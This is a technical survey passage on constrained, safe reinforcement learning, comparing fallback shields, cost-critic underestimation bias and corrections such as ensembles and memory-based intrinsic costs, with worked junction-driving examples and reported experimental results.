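To see the difference, suppose an agent crosses ten junctions in a row. At each one, going fast carries a 0.3 risk of a collision, which ends the episode, and going slow carries none. The task policy goes fast 80% of the time, and the acceptable risk is 0.35. With an exact critic, Recovery RL lets the agent go fast at the last junction, where the risk is 0.3. One junction earlier, the critic also counts the task policy's risk at the last junction, which is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, so the risk of going fast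 is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.24 = 0.468. This is above the limit, so the recovery policy takes over and goes slow. The same happens at every earlier junction, so the total risk is the 0.24 from the last one.

Under RECREG's definition, going fast has a risk of only 0.3 at every junction, because the fallback would go slow at all the others. A fixed threshold of 0.35 would therefore let the task policy go fast at all ten, with a 94% chance of a collision. Goodall and Belardinelli avoid this by giving each step its own threshold ε_t and requiring the thresholds to sum to at most the total permitted risk ε. With ten equal thresholds of 0.035, the agent never goes fast. If the first junction gets the whole 0.35, the agent may go fast there but must go slow at the rest.

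Goodall and Belardinelli criticise Recovery RL because its critic can reject actions that would be safe if the fallback took over afterwards. This is why Recovery RL rejects fast at the first junction. They prove that, for any task policy, the probability of a violation is at most ε if the fallback's risk is below ε in every starting state and the thresholds sum to at most ε.

These conditions are not quite sufficient when the fallback carries risk. Suppose ε is 0.10, split equally over two steps. At the first step, every action has an 8% risk, so the fallback takes over but cannot avoid that risk. At the second step, the task policy may take an action with a 4% risk because the threshold is 5%. The total risk is 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.04, or about 11.7%, which exceeds ε. A safe version of the condition would add the fallback's starting risk to the sum of the thresholds and require the total to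 stay within ε.

Both designs must also train the task policy when the executed action differs from the one it proposed. Thananjeyan and colleagues record the outcome under the proposed action, as if the override were part of the environment. Their safety critic still learns from the combined policy's actual behaviour. Goodall and Belardinelli argue that under this scheme the task policy could keep proposing high-reward but unsafe actions, so they assign rejected actions a value of zero.

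Thananjeyan and colleagues report that Recovery RL traded off task successes against violations 2 to 20 times as well as the next best method in simulation, and 3 times as well on a physical robot avoiding obstacles. Goodall and Belardinelli compared their method, RECREG, with another shield, ProbShield, in four small environments where both methods knew the exact transition probabilities. RECREG earned more reward in all four. Its safety probability was at least 0.997 in three of them, against targets of 0.95 to 0.99. In the fourth it was 0.951, with a reported uncertainty of 0.009, slightly below the target of 0.96.

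### Adding the cost already incurred

A budget on total cost requires a different switching rule, because the cost so far reduces what remains. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, the agent may take its proposed action a_t only if

c_<t + γ^t Q̄(s_t, a_t) < d.

Here c_<t is the discounted cost already incurred in the episode. Q̄ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking a_t and then following the fallback. To calculate it, the method runs the fallback in a learned model of the environment and adds a penalty at every step where the model is uncertain. If the sum reaches the budget d, the fallback acts instead.

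The paper's theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this rule keeps the expected cost within budget in every training episode. It requires several assumptions:

- The fallback meets the budget under every model of the environment that is consistent with the prior knowledge.
- The environment's noise is Gaussian, with the same variance at every step.
- The dynamics, reward and cost change smoothly, with known limits on how fast.
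- The dynamics have a known bound on their complexity, and the learned model's error bars contain the true dynamics.

The proof also assumes that once the fallback takes over, it keeps control for the rest of the episode. But the rule as printed repeats the check at every step, so the main policy could regain control.

Even with a permanent switch, the rule can exceed the budget when outcomes are random. Suppose the agent faces two junctions with a budget of 0.2, and the fallback always goes slow. A third option, "brisk", has a 15% chance of a collision that costs 1. At the first junction, brisk passes the check because 0.15 is below 0.2. If there is no collision, the incurred cost is still 0, so brisk passes again at the second junction. The expected cost is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.15, or about 0.28, which is over the budget because the fallback takes over only after a collision has already exceeded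 it.

Discounting doesn't remove the problem, since with γ = 0.9 the expected cost is still about 0.26. Smooth costs and Gaussian noise don't rule it out either. The proof bounds the expected cost before each step, but the agent switches only in episodes that have gone badly and keeps taking risks in the lucky ones. The theorem therefore does not hold as generally as stated. Brahmanage and Kumar make the underlying point that, in random environments, an agent that tracks its exact remaining budget and retreats to the most conservative policy when necessary may still break the limit on expected cost.

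The method nevertheless stayed within budget throughout training on all five simulated tasks in which the fallback came from a simulator with different dynamics. On a real remote-controlled race car that had to drive around three tyres, it earned roughly twice the fallback's reward and kept within the cost limit across five repetitions. It also remained safe when the researchers added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions that range from −1 to 1. The uncertainty penalty probably helps by leaving a margin that can absorb some of the cost the rule misses. In a pole-balancing task, larger penalties made the agent meet the constraint more consistently without much loss of reward.

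The main policy can also learn to trigger the fallback less often. During training in the learned model, an episode ends when the fallback would take over, and the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the fallback would earn from then on. This encourages the agent to find behaviour that earns more reward without triggering the fallback. Without these early endings, costs stayed high in the pole-balancing and simulated race-car tasks.

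### Removing every action that exceeds the budget

Brahmanage and Kumar's agent may only take actions whose lowest achievable expected cost, Q*(s, a), is within its current budget δ. Whether this keeps the agent safe depends on how it updates δ. Write V*(s) for the lowest achievable expected cost from state s. If neither the environment nor the policy is random, the agent can track the exact remaining budget:

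δ′ = (δ − c) / γ.

The division by γ converts the remaining budget into next-step units. In a random environment, they replace this rule with

δ′ = V*(s′) + (δ − Q*(s, a)) / γ.

This rule is easier to understand through the margin δ − V*(s), the amount by which the budget exceeds the lowest achievable cost. An action reduces the margin by Q*(s, a) − V*(s), its extra expected cost compared with the safest choice. Luck changes V*(s′) but not the margin. At the two junctions, the agent starts with a margin of 0.2, and brisk uses 0.15. The remaining 0.05 is too small to choose brisk again, even if the first caused no collision. The total expected cost is 0.15, compared with 0.28 under the previous rule.

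The restriction works for any policy that obeys it. The policy's expected cost equals the lowest achievable cost plus the discounted sum of these extra amounts, and that sum cannot exceed the initial margin because the margin can never become negative. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that the expected cost therefore stays within the original budget, provided that the budget is at least the lowest achievable cost. The safety argument does not depend on the reward.

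The restriction can be too strict. At the original junction, it rules out the mixture of fast and slow that would use the full budget. In grid worlds where Brahmanage and Kumar could compute the best complying policy exactly, their method met the cost limit but earned slightly less reward than that policy. The gap closed as the movements became less random.

The offline version enforces the restriction less directly. It trains a cost critic to estimate the minimum cost of each action, pairs each recorded action with a random budget no smaller than that estimate, and trains a policy on these examples. Offline training keeps the policy close to the examples, but no filter checks its actions when it runs. The theorem requires forbidden actions to have zero probability, and imitating permitted examples does not guarantee that.

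On the DSRL benchmark, the average cost was within budget on all 38 tasks. Each average covers three training runs and three budgets, with 20 test episodes, so it can hide individual failures. For one running task, the average was 0.98 of the budget with a standard deviation of 0.72, which suggests that some results were well over budget.

Brahmanage and Kumar also trained a policy on about two years of ship movements in the Singapore Strait. In the test scenarios, the recorded ships came within 555 metres of another vessel 30% of the time, and the learned policy reduced this to 26% while reaching its destination in 88% of episodes. A competing method reduced the figure to 11% but never reached its destination.

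### Imperfect fallbacks and critic errors

The lowest achievable cost describes the best possible safe behaviour, which may be better than anything the engineer has built. Suppose the override at the junction rejects the action "fast", but its replacement fails one time in ten and the car goes fast anyway. The task policy proposes "fast" 80% of the time and going fast has a cost of 0.3, so the true cost of approaching is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.024. Even with perfect critics, the designs would give different estimates.

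| Design | What the critic estimates | Estimate for approaching |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Smallest achievable worst violation | No violation |
| Brahmanage and Kumar | Lowest achievable cost | 0 |
| Goodall and Belardinelli | Risk if the fallback takes over | 0.03 |
| *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* | Cost if the fallback takes over, plus an uncertainty penalty | At least 0.03 |
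| Thananjeyan and colleagues | Risk of the combined policy | 0.024 |

The first two estimates leave out the replacement's failures. An estimate based on the actual fallback includes them but is slightly too high here, because the task policy sometimes chooses slow on its own. Only the combined policy's critic gives the exact value, but it becomes outdated whenever the task policy changes.

Errors in the critic matter most near the threshold. If it estimates the cost of going fast as 0.18 instead of 0.30, going fast falls within the budget of 0.2, and the true cost of approaching rises from 0 to 0.24. An estimate of 0.21 would also be too low, but the agent would still go slow. Thananjeyan and colleagues say that Recovery RL similarly protects the agent if the critic is correct and the recovery policy lowers the risk.

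Brahmanage and Kumar moved the critic's estimate closer to the minimum by lowering the expectile, which determines how strongly the regression favours low costs, from 0.4 to 0.2. This lets more actions fit within a given budget, and the measured cost rose in seven of eight tasks. It rose from 0.21 to 1.19 times the budget in a hopping task and from 1.19 to 2.19 in a swimming task. In the eighth task, which involved a rolling ball, it fell from 3.79 to 0.07. Brahmanage and Kumar describe lower settings as more conservative, but in most of these tasks the lower setting made the policy less safe. Violations increased only slightly when they instead stopped the critic's training early, at 20%, 50% or 80% of the usual steps.

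Goodall and Belardinelli calculate how much data would make a learned model accurate enough for their shield. The required number of visits to every pair of state and action grows with

(H / ε′)² · |S| · log(|A||S| / δ),

where H is the number of steps within which danger must become detectable, ε′ is the permitted error in the risk, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the permitted chance of failure. With 100 states, a horizon of 10 steps and a permitted error of 0.01, this is of the order of 100 million visits to each pair, before the logarithm and a constant factor. In their experiments with unknown dynamics, the shield reached its target in almost all of the small environments, and most of the shortfalls occurred in those with more states.

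## Why learned costs come out too low, and how they are raised

Suppose a cost critic's errors average zero over all actions. An agent that prefers actions with low estimated cost will still tend to pick those whose cost the critic has underestimated, so the estimates for the chosen actions will be too low on average.

### The selection effect

Let Q_c(a) be the true cost of action a in some state, and let the critic's estimate be Q_c(a) + ε(a), where every error ε(a) has a mean of zero. The lowest estimate can never exceed the estimate for any particular action. Its expected value is therefore at most Q_c(a) for every a, including the action whose true cost is lowest:

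E[ min ( Q_c(a) + ε(a) ) ] ≤ min Q_c(a).

The errors need not be independent or normally distributed. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) and the paper by Gao and colleagues both start from this inequality and credit it to Thrun and Schwartz (1993).

If two actions both have a true cost of 10, and their estimates have independent, zero-mean normal errors with standard deviation 2, the expected minimum of the two estimates is about 8.87, or 2/√π ≈ 1.13 below the true cost. The expected minimum falls to 7.67 with five such actions and 6.92 with ten, because a large negative error is more likely to occur among more estimates.

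The effect is weaker when one action is clearly safer. If the second action's true cost is 14, the expected minimum estimate is 9.90, only 0.10 below the lowest true cost. But in about 8% of cases, errors give the second action the lower estimate, and the agent takes it. The average true cost of the chosen action is then 10.31, about 0.4 above the expected minimum estimate.

### How the shortfall spreads

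The minimising update puts the lowest estimate into its target, so the critic learns the shortfall as if it were a fact about the environment. The state one step earlier inherits it, multiplied by γ, and adds a shortfall of its own when the learner compares actions there. If b is the shortfall at each decision, an estimate made n decisions earlier is too low by

b (γ + γ² + … + γⁿ).

With b = 1.13 and γ = 0.99, ten decisions produce a total shortfall of about 10.7. This assumes the errors keep a standard deviation of 2 in every state. More data usually shrinks the errors, but a neural network with limited capacity and training time always has some error left.

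An evaluation update has no minimum in its target, so it avoids the problem when the policy is fixed. If the policy's probabilities don't depend on the critic's errors, averaging the estimates with those probabilities leaves the mean error at zero. In actor-critic training, however, the actor learns from the critic. Each update makes actions with low estimated cost more likely, so the policy gradually shifts toward the actions that a minimum would select immediately.

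Gao and colleagues adapt an argument about reward critics to show this. Starting from the current policy, let π be the result of a small step that lowers the true cost, and let π̂ be the result of the same step on the critic's estimates. Write Q̂_c for an estimate and Q_c for a true value. On average,

Q̂_c(π̂) ≤ Q̂_c(π) ≤ Q_c(π) ≤ Q_c(π̂).

The first inequality holds because π̂ came from lowering the estimated cost, and the last because π came from lowering the true cost. The middle one assumes that the critic does not already overestimate the cost of π on average. Together they imply that the critic underestimates the cost of π̂, the policy produced using its estimates. If the critic's initial estimates were far too high, this conclusion would not hold for a while.

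The actor selects more strongly for low cost estimates as the multiplier λ, the weight on cost in its objective, increases. Suppose the two actions also have equal true rewards, and the reward estimates have independent errors of standard deviation 2. If λ is 0, the actor ignores the cost critic, and the cost estimate for its chosen action is unbiased. At λ = 1, the estimate is on average 0.80 too low, and for very large λ the shortfall approaches the full 1.13. Training raises λ when the budget appears exceeded, so the bias is largest when an accurate cost estimate matters most.

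Experience corrects underestimated costs more readily than overestimated ones. If the agent takes an action because its estimated cost is too low, it observes the real cost and can revise the estimate. It tends to avoid actions whose estimated costs are too high, so those errors can persist, but they do little harm to safety. This might suggest that an agent trained only on fresh data from its own policy would soon correct its underestimates.

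### What the measurements show

Wu and colleagues measured the bias in the cost estimates of SAC-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier to soft actor-critic, a widely used off-policy algorithm. In one of their two simulated tasks, a robot must press the right button while avoiding obstacles; in the other, a one-legged robot called Hopper must run without exceeding a speed limit. At intervals during training, they compared the critic's estimate with the average discounted cost of 100 test episodes. The critic severely underestimated the cost in both tasks, and the policies did poorly at staying within the cost limit. The paper shows the errors only as curves, with axes from −10 to 0 for the button task and from −40 to 40 for Hopper, so their order of magnitude is clear but not their exact size.

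Gao and colleagues measured the underestimation against 1,000 episodes in two on-policy algorithms. These were constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy, and PID-Lagrangian, which adjusts the multiplier with a feedback controller. On-policy data alone therefore does not remove the bias.

The selection effect may not explain all of the underestimation. A new critic usually starts with estimates near zero and needs many updates to reach a high true cost. Gao and colleagues prove that if the targets are correct, each update with step size α leaves a fraction 1 − α of the old error. With a true cost of 10, a starting estimate of 0 and α = 0.01, the estimate after 100 updates is only 6.3. In practice the early targets are also too low, because they contain the critic's own estimates of later costs.

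Results from Li and colleagues fit this second explanation. Early in training on navigation tasks where costs are rare, the critics underestimated cost, and both training and test costs exceeded the limit. Li and colleagues conclude that in such tasks this bias limits safety more than the exploration method does. Correcting for selection among noisy estimates would only partly reduce the underestimation in a critic trained on data with hardly any costs.

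### Taking the larger of two critics

Reward critics have the opposite problem, since an agent that looks for high estimates selects overestimates. TD3 popularized a simple remedy, which is to train two critics and use the smaller estimate. For costs, the corresponding remedy is to use the larger estimate.

Applying the reward rule to costs unchanged, by taking the smaller of two estimates, lowers cost estimates further. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) trains two safety critics to estimate the expected cost of the task policy, and it builds their targets from the smaller estimate "to prevent overestimation". If the true cost is 10 and the two estimates have independent errors with standard deviation 2, the smaller one averages 8.87, even without any selection among actions. The method uses these critics to extend a simulated look-ahead, so the bias lowers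 the estimated cost of what happens after the simulated steps.

Taking the larger of the two critics' estimates works well in the two-action example. Each action has an expected estimate of 11.13, and the expected minimum over the two actions is 10.20, slightly above the true cost. With five actions, the expected minimum is 9.24, which is below the true cost but closer to it than the 7.67 from a single critic. Taking the larger estimate adds a fixed amount on average, but the shortfall grows with the number of actions, so the correction can be too large in some states and too small in others.

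Gao and colleagues used the larger of two critics' cost estimates with PID-Lagrangian in two navigation tasks, one with a simple point robot and one with a car. This reduced the underestimation but did not eliminate it. They attribute the rest to neural networks changing slowly, which keeps the two critics' errors correlated, so the larger estimate is often too low as well.

Using more critics does not guarantee an upper bound either. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that adapt to a new task from their history, without changing the network's weights. A shield takes the highest of four critics' cost estimates for each candidate action and makes the action less likely if that estimate exceeds the remaining budget. In training, the target uses the larger estimate from two critics drawn at random with replacement.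 A quarter of the time, both draws pick the same critic, so the target gets no upward correction.

Kwon and colleagues checked how often the cost estimate for the chosen action was at least the cost just observed plus the discounted lowest estimate among the next candidate actions. If the estimates pass this check at every step, no earlier estimate leaves out a cost that the critic predicts later. They compared the average of the four critics' estimates with the maximum, using trajectories from 50 evaluation tasks in each environment.

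| Environment | Steps that pass, average of four | Steps that pass, maximum of four |
|---|---|---|
| Dark room (grid navigation) | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| Point robot | 93.2% | 89.8% |
| Car robot | 78.6% | 89.8% |
| HalfCheetah (running) | 72.8% | 70.5% |
| Ant (running) | 88.6% | 89.9% |

Taking the maximum improved the result in three environments and slightly worsened it in two. It can worsen the result because it raises both the estimate for the current action and the next-step estimate which that has to cover. The check also compares the critics' estimates only with one another, so critics that underestimated every future cost by a similar proportion could pass it often and still make unsafe actions look safe.

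### An ensemble mean plus a margin

Wu and colleagues' correction, Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL), uses the disagreement between critics to decide how much to add. It trains E cost critics with the same architecture on the same data, starting from different random weights. The actor and the multiplier then use

Q_c^UCB = mean of the E estimates + k × their standard deviation.

UCB stands for upper confidence bound, and k sets the degree of caution. On the approach to the junction, the deployed policy's true cost is 0.24 and the budget is 0.2. Suppose four critics estimate this cost as 0.14, 0.18, 0.20 and 0.24. Their mean of 0.19 is within budget. Their standard deviation is 0.036, so k = 0.5 gives a bound of 0.208. This is still below the true cost, but it correctly puts the policy over budget. With k = 2 the bound is 0.262.

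CAL computes each critic's target from that critic's own estimate for the next action, which is sampled from the current actor, and leaves this bound out of the target. The margin therefore doesn't accumulate from step to step, as it would if every target contained it. But if a critic underestimates the cost at later steps, its estimates for earlier steps are also too low, and the margin has to cover the total shortfall.

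The second part of CAL counters instability. An augmented Lagrangian adds a penalty on the squared gap between the bound and the budget, which in effect replaces the multiplier λ in the actor's objective with

max{ 0, λ + η (Q_c^UCB − d) },

where η is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1 and η = 10, a bound 0.05 above the budget raises the weight on cost to 1.5, and a bound 0.05 below it lowers the weight to 0.5. The actor reacts at once, without waiting for λ to adjust. Wu and colleagues expect the policy to settle near a good solution, where it collects more data on the actions that matter. The critics should then agree more closely, and the margin should shrink. In their two example tasks, the standard deviation did fall towards zero and the bound approached the measured cost.

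CAL was tested on five navigation tasks and four running tasks with speed limits, using six training runs per task. With 100,000 to 500,000 training steps, it outperformed three other off-policy methods on every task. It also matched the reward of the best on-policy methods, which trained for 5 million steps, and none of those methods met the cost limit on all nine tasks.

CAL updated its networks 20 times per environment step in most tasks, far more often than the other methods did by default, so the comparison may have favored it. Wu and colleagues therefore gave the off-policy baselines the same number of updates in two tasks. The baselines earned more reward but did not keep to the cost limit any better.

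The ablations, in which they changed one part at a time, show what each part contributes:

- With k = 0, the actor uses the plain average of the critics. Violations rose sharply, and in two button-pressing tasks the final policy still exceeded the limit. Higher values of k generally lowered the cost, but very high values held back the reward.
- With η = 0, performance swung widely, which hurt both reward and safety. Very large values slowed the improvement in reward.
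- More critics generally lowered the cost. The effect was small in two easier tasks and clearer in a harder one with a car.

Setting k = 0 averages the critics, which already weakens the selection effect. In the two-action example, the mean of four independent critics has an error with a standard deviation of 1 instead of 2, so the expected minimum rises from 8.87 to 9.44. With k = 0, the remaining bias was still enough to make policies unsafe in practice. Using the bound without the augmented Lagrangian, even with a much larger k, led to more violations during training than full CAL with k = 0.5.

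Li and colleagues later tested CAL independently. They reduced its updates to one per environment step because they expected the original setting to be too cautious when costs are rare. On five navigation tasks, they describe the bias of every baseline, including CAL, as either over-conservative or unstable. The bias of their own method, which pools several critics' cost predictions and in some tasks discards the lowest ones, converged to zero.

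They also trained CAL and a SAC-Lagrangian baseline in simulated traffic and ran each finished policy for 2,000 episodes. At an intersection without traffic lights, CAL collided 23 times and the baseline 33. At a T-junction, CAL collided 36 times and the baseline 55, but CAL also ran out of time in 17 episodes, while the baseline never did. In an overtaking scenario, CAL collided 186 times and the baseline 194. These are again single training runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

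### Four weeks of live advertising

Wu and colleagues also ran CAL on a real advertising platform. The platform bids for advertising slots on behalf of advertisers, who each set a target for the sales they want in return for their spending. The policy scales each bid by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5. Its reward is the total that advertisers pay, and it violates the constraint when an advertiser's return falls short of the target.

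The trial covered 47,244 advertisers and 204.8 million bids. Each week, the platform ran a fixed policy, collected 51.2 million records, and then updated the policy on data sampled from the whole history. A policy that looked safe because its cost was underestimated would therefore have done damage for a full week before anyone could correct it. Each advertiser switched between the different algorithms' policies so that differences between advertisers would not distort the comparison.

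The four competing methods were WCSAC, which trains against the average of the costliest outcomes; CVPO, another off-policy method; CUP, an on-policy method that pulls each update back towards the constraint; and SAC-PIDLag, which is SAC-Lagrangian with a feedback controller for the multiplier. The table shows how often each violated the advertisers' targets.

| Week | WCSAC | CVPO | CUP | SAC-PIDLag | CAL |
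|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.43% | 31.66% | 31.86% | 32.30% | 30.55% |
| 2 | 25.51% | 23.44% | 22.63% | 25.77% | 23.04% |
| 3 | 22.57% | 21.38% | 20.88% | 23.12% | 18.15% |
| 4 | 22.70% | 20.52% | 19.50% | 23.07% | 17.26% |

CAL had the lowest violation rate only in the last two weeks. WCSAC was slightly better in the first week and CUP in the second. CAL also brought in the highest payments every week, so it did not achieve its lower violation rates by bidding less. The size of this lead is hard to judge because Wu and colleagues normalised the figures. WCSAC has a payment of exactly 0 in week 3 but a violation rate of 22.57%, which suggests that the normalisation moved the zero point.

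The trial is evidence that the whole method works in a commercial system, but weaker evidence for the upper bound. The trial did not test CAL with k = 0, and the paper gives no margins of error for the rates. The constraint also limited the ratio of two totals rather than a single total, and Wu and colleagues changed the algorithm to handle it. Even in its best week, CAL missed the target in more than one case out of six.

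### Raising the cost near remembered danger

CAL adds a margin wherever its critics disagree. Gao and colleagues' method, Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE), adds one wherever the agent is close to a state that has already caused a cost. It stores such states from the previous policy's episodes in a memory. For each new state s, it finds the ten nearest stored states and computes an extra "intrinsic" cost

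c_I(s) = √( Σ ξ / (ℓ² + ξ) ),

where ℓ is the distance to a stored state, the sum covers the ten neighbours, and ξ = 0.001. If all ten stored states coincide with s, the extra cost is √10, or about 3.2. If they all lie at a distance of 0.1, it is 0.95, and at a distance of 1 it is only 0.1. The method then normalises these values. To save computation, it measures distances after a random projection has compressed the states to fewer dimensions.

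The critic's target becomes

c + β c_I + γ Q_c(s′, a′),

with a′ chosen by the current policy. A fixed β could replace underestimation with overestimation, so MICE adjusts it after each update n according to the bias that remains:

β_new = max{ γⁿ ( β − α (Q_n − Q*) / c_I ), 0 }.

Here Q_n is the current estimate and Q* is the true value. Early in training, when γⁿ is close to 1, if β = 0.5, α = 0.1 and c_I = 1, an estimate that is 2 too low raises β to 0.7, and one that is 2 too high lowers it to 0.3.

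In the theory, Q* is the optimal cost value, which is unknown during training. In practice, Gao and colleagues replace it with the discounted cost of fresh episodes from the current policy. The correction therefore moves the critic towards the cost of the policy the agent executes in training, which is more useful for checking a budget. Their convergence theorem gives the optimal value as the limit, but for a fixed policy, using this target makes the update a form of policy evaluation, and its limit is that policy's own cost.

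The factor γⁿ shrinks the extra cost toward zero, as the theorem requires, but as printed it does this even if the critic's estimates are still too low. With γ = 0.99, less than 1% of the correction remains by the 500th update, so a bias that lasted that long would go largely uncorrected.

In the same comparison with 1,000 episodes, MICE's bias approached zero, while the other methods' estimates remained well below the true cost. Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation and four running tasks, with 10 million steps and six runs each. MICE greatly reduced violations in the navigation tasks at similar or better reward, and it stayed within the limit throughout training in the running tasks. In one navigation task, they changed the cost budget from 25 to 15 and to 0, and MICE adapted to each.

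The most instructive ablation replaced the intrinsic cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. All three values reduced the reward, and 5 led to more violations than 3. A constant raises the estimates for safe and dangerous states alike, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer the safe ones. The effect of a correction therefore depends on which states it applies to as well as on its size. Using more neighbours made the policy safer but took more computation.

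The memory adds almost no extra cost to a state unlike any it has stored, however hazardous that state is, and it stays empty until the agent has incurred some costs. For applications such as driving, where incurring those costs would be unacceptable, Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from an existing dataset. They also note that the current rule stores every state with a positive cost, which could fill the memory with harmless states if the cost signal were noisy.

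### What an upper bound costs

If an estimate really is an upper bound, every policy it places within budget is safe. But it also rules out some safe policies, possibly including the best one. *Don't Trade Off Safety*, which uses the same mean-plus-margin formula with offline data, accepts a smaller set of feasible policies in exchange for safety.

At the junction, the best policy goes fast with probability 2/3, which uses the whole budget of 0.2 and earns a reward of 8.67. If the estimated cost is 0.05 too high, the agent can go fast only half the time, and its reward drops to 8. If the estimate is 0.05 too low, the agent goes fast with probability 5/6 and earns 9.33, but its true cost is 0.25, which is 25% over budget. Designers usually prefer to err on the high side because they lose some reward but still satisfy the constraint.

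Caution about cost can greatly reduce reward. In Kwon and colleagues' HalfCheetah task, the shield cut the average cost per episode from 1.84 to 0.35 but also cut the return by 39%, from 253 to 154. They suggest that errors in the learned model of the environment made the shield too cautious there. In the other four environments, the shielded agent got a higher return than the unshielded one after a few episodes, so caution does not always reduce reward.

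Some designers worry more about overestimation. Zhang and Guo add their penalty on large critic outputs to prevent it, which lowers estimates, as the selection effect does. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains an ensemble much like CAL's but also computes a lower bound on cost, which it uses to choose exploratory actions. Readers therefore cannot tell from a description such as "ensemble of cost critics" whether a method raises or lowers its estimates.

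### When the critics are wrong together

The spread of an ensemble measures only the errors on which its critics differ. If all the critics make the same mistake, their standard deviation is zero and the bound equals the mistaken estimate. The table uses the two-action example, in which the true cost is 10, to compare independent errors with errors that have a correlation of 0.9 between critics. Each entry is the expected lowest estimate over the two actions.

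| Estimate used for each action | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| One critic | 8.87 | 8.87 |
| Smaller of two critics | 7.94 | 8.53 |
| Larger of two critics | 10.20 | 9.25 |
| Mean of four critics | 9.44 | 8.91 |
| Mean of four plus 0.5 standard deviations | 10.20 | 9.17 |
| Mean of four plus 2 standard deviations | 12.25 | 9.90 |

If the errors are independent, k = 0.5 is about right and k = 2 is far too cautious, but if they are correlated, even k = 2 leaves the estimate slightly low. The right value of k so depends on the correlation, which an engineer cannot infer from the ensemble's spread. The only way to find a suitable value is to run the policy and compare its measured cost with the estimates.

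Cost critics can share errors because they learn from the same data and their targets contain the same kind of shortfall. When costs are rare, the critics may all predict almost none because none of them has seen enough examples. Wu and colleagues found signs of this in their button task, where the upper bound failed to overestimate the cost early in training, and they attribute the failure to the rarity of costs. Li and colleagues note that the critics in their own method learn from pooled predictions, which makes their updates highly correlated and may suppress disagreement about unfamiliar actions.

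MICE's adjustment of β can detect a shared error because it compares the critic's estimates with costs from real episodes. That comparison needs fresh episodes from the current policy, which an on-policy algorithm collects anyway. An off-policy algorithm would have to run extra episodes and lose some of the data efficiency that was the reason for using it.

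## Data from older and exploring policies

An off-policy learner gets most of its data from policies it no longer uses, and some from an exploring policy not meant for deployment. Each stored step is still a true record of the environment. If a car drove fast through a junction and collided, that is evidence about driving fast there, whichever policy chose the action. But the policy affects how often each state and action appears in the data.

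### Correct actions, thin coverage

A one-step evaluation update can correct for actions chosen by an older policy, as expected SARSA did at the junction. Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026) explain in *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* that the stored step can come from any policy because the current policy enters the target only at the next state. This works only if the critic evaluates state-action pairs. A critic that evaluates states alone has the recorded action's cost in its target, so at the junction it would learn the logged policy's 0.06 instead of the deployed policy's 0.24.

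The update cannot make up for data missing from the buffer. Suppose an episode starts at a fork between a road to the junction and a risk-free bypass. The current policy takes the junction road 90% of the time and then goes fast 80% of the time. Its expected cost is 0.24 once it reaches the junction, so its expected cost per episode is 0.9 × 0.24 = 0.216, slightly over the budget of 0.2. The older policies took the junction road 10% of the time and went fast on 20% of those visits, so 1,000 stored episodes contain only about 20 cases of going fast.

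An estimate from 20 cases is right on average but imprecise. If the collision risk is 0.3, there is a 42% chance of five or fewer collisions in those 20 cases, which would put the current policy's estimated cost at 0.18 or less and make the policy appear safe. If the current policy had produced the 1,000 episodes, they would contain about 720 cases instead of 20.

*Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (Bai, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves an error bound for reward critics that are linear in a set of features. The bound grows as coverage gets worse. For a critic with a separate table entry for every state-action pair, the coverage term is a sum over pairs of the target policy's visit frequency divided by the behaviour policy's. For going fast at the junction, this ratio is 0.72 / 0.02 = 36. Missing data about roads that the target policy never takes do not affect the bound. *Explaining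 Off-Policy Actor-Critic From A Bias-Variance Perspective* (2021) proves that fitting one-step targets brings the critic closer to the current policy's values, but it measures closeness over the states and actions in the buffer.

Bai and colleagues show that discarding old data improves coverage, because newer samples match the current policy better, but that keeping a broad mix of old and new samples reduces statistical error. *Policy as Data* (2026) describes the same trade-off for the actor's updates, where a short window of data reduces the mismatch with the current policy but raises the variance.

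Rare costs make coverage harder, because as a policy becomes safer, it fills the buffer with harmless steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) therefore keeps unsafe steps in a separate buffer and takes a fixed share of every training batch from it. This keeps old failures in the training data, but it can distort the critic's estimates of risks that depend on chance. If half of the examples of going fast came from the unsafe buffer, the critic would learn a risk of 0.5 instead of 0.3, which errs on the side of caution.

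### Averages over the buffer's states

The budget applies to the expected cost from the starting states, but many off-policy algorithms check it by averaging the critic's estimates over states from the replay buffer, which can give the wrong total even when each estimate is exact. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) describes this practice in the standard Lagrangian methods it builds on, which use buffer states to update both the actor and the multiplier.

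In the example, half of the stored states are forks, with a cost value of 0.216 under the current policy. Another 5% are junctions, with a value of 0.24, and 45% are on the bypass, with a value of 0. The average is 0.12, so the policy appears to have 40% of its budget left although it is over the limit. The same values average 0.216 over the states that the current policy visits.

The buffer average can also overestimate the current policy's cost. If the older policies took the junction road 90% of the time and the current one takes it 10% of the time, the buffer average is again 0.12, but the true cost is 0.024.

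Liu and colleagues partly correct their critic with fresh data. They subtract the measured discounted cost of the current training epoch from the critic's average over a batch and treat the difference as the critic's error. In the original example, the difference is 0.12 − 0.216 = −0.096, so the correction would raise the estimate for going fast from 0.30 to 0.396, even though 0.30 was exact. In the reverse case, it would lower the estimate to 0.204. They acknowledge that the two averages cover different states and different amounts of remaining time, and call the correction a heuristic. They use it only to help choose safer reference actions for training the actor.

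*Off-Policy Policy Gradient with State Distribution Correction* (2019) criticised earlier actor-critic methods for reweighting actions but not states, and obtained better policies by correcting both. Most algorithms still ignore the mismatch in state distributions. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) warns that this can produce suboptimal solutions, but cites some evidence that large networks avoid the problem.

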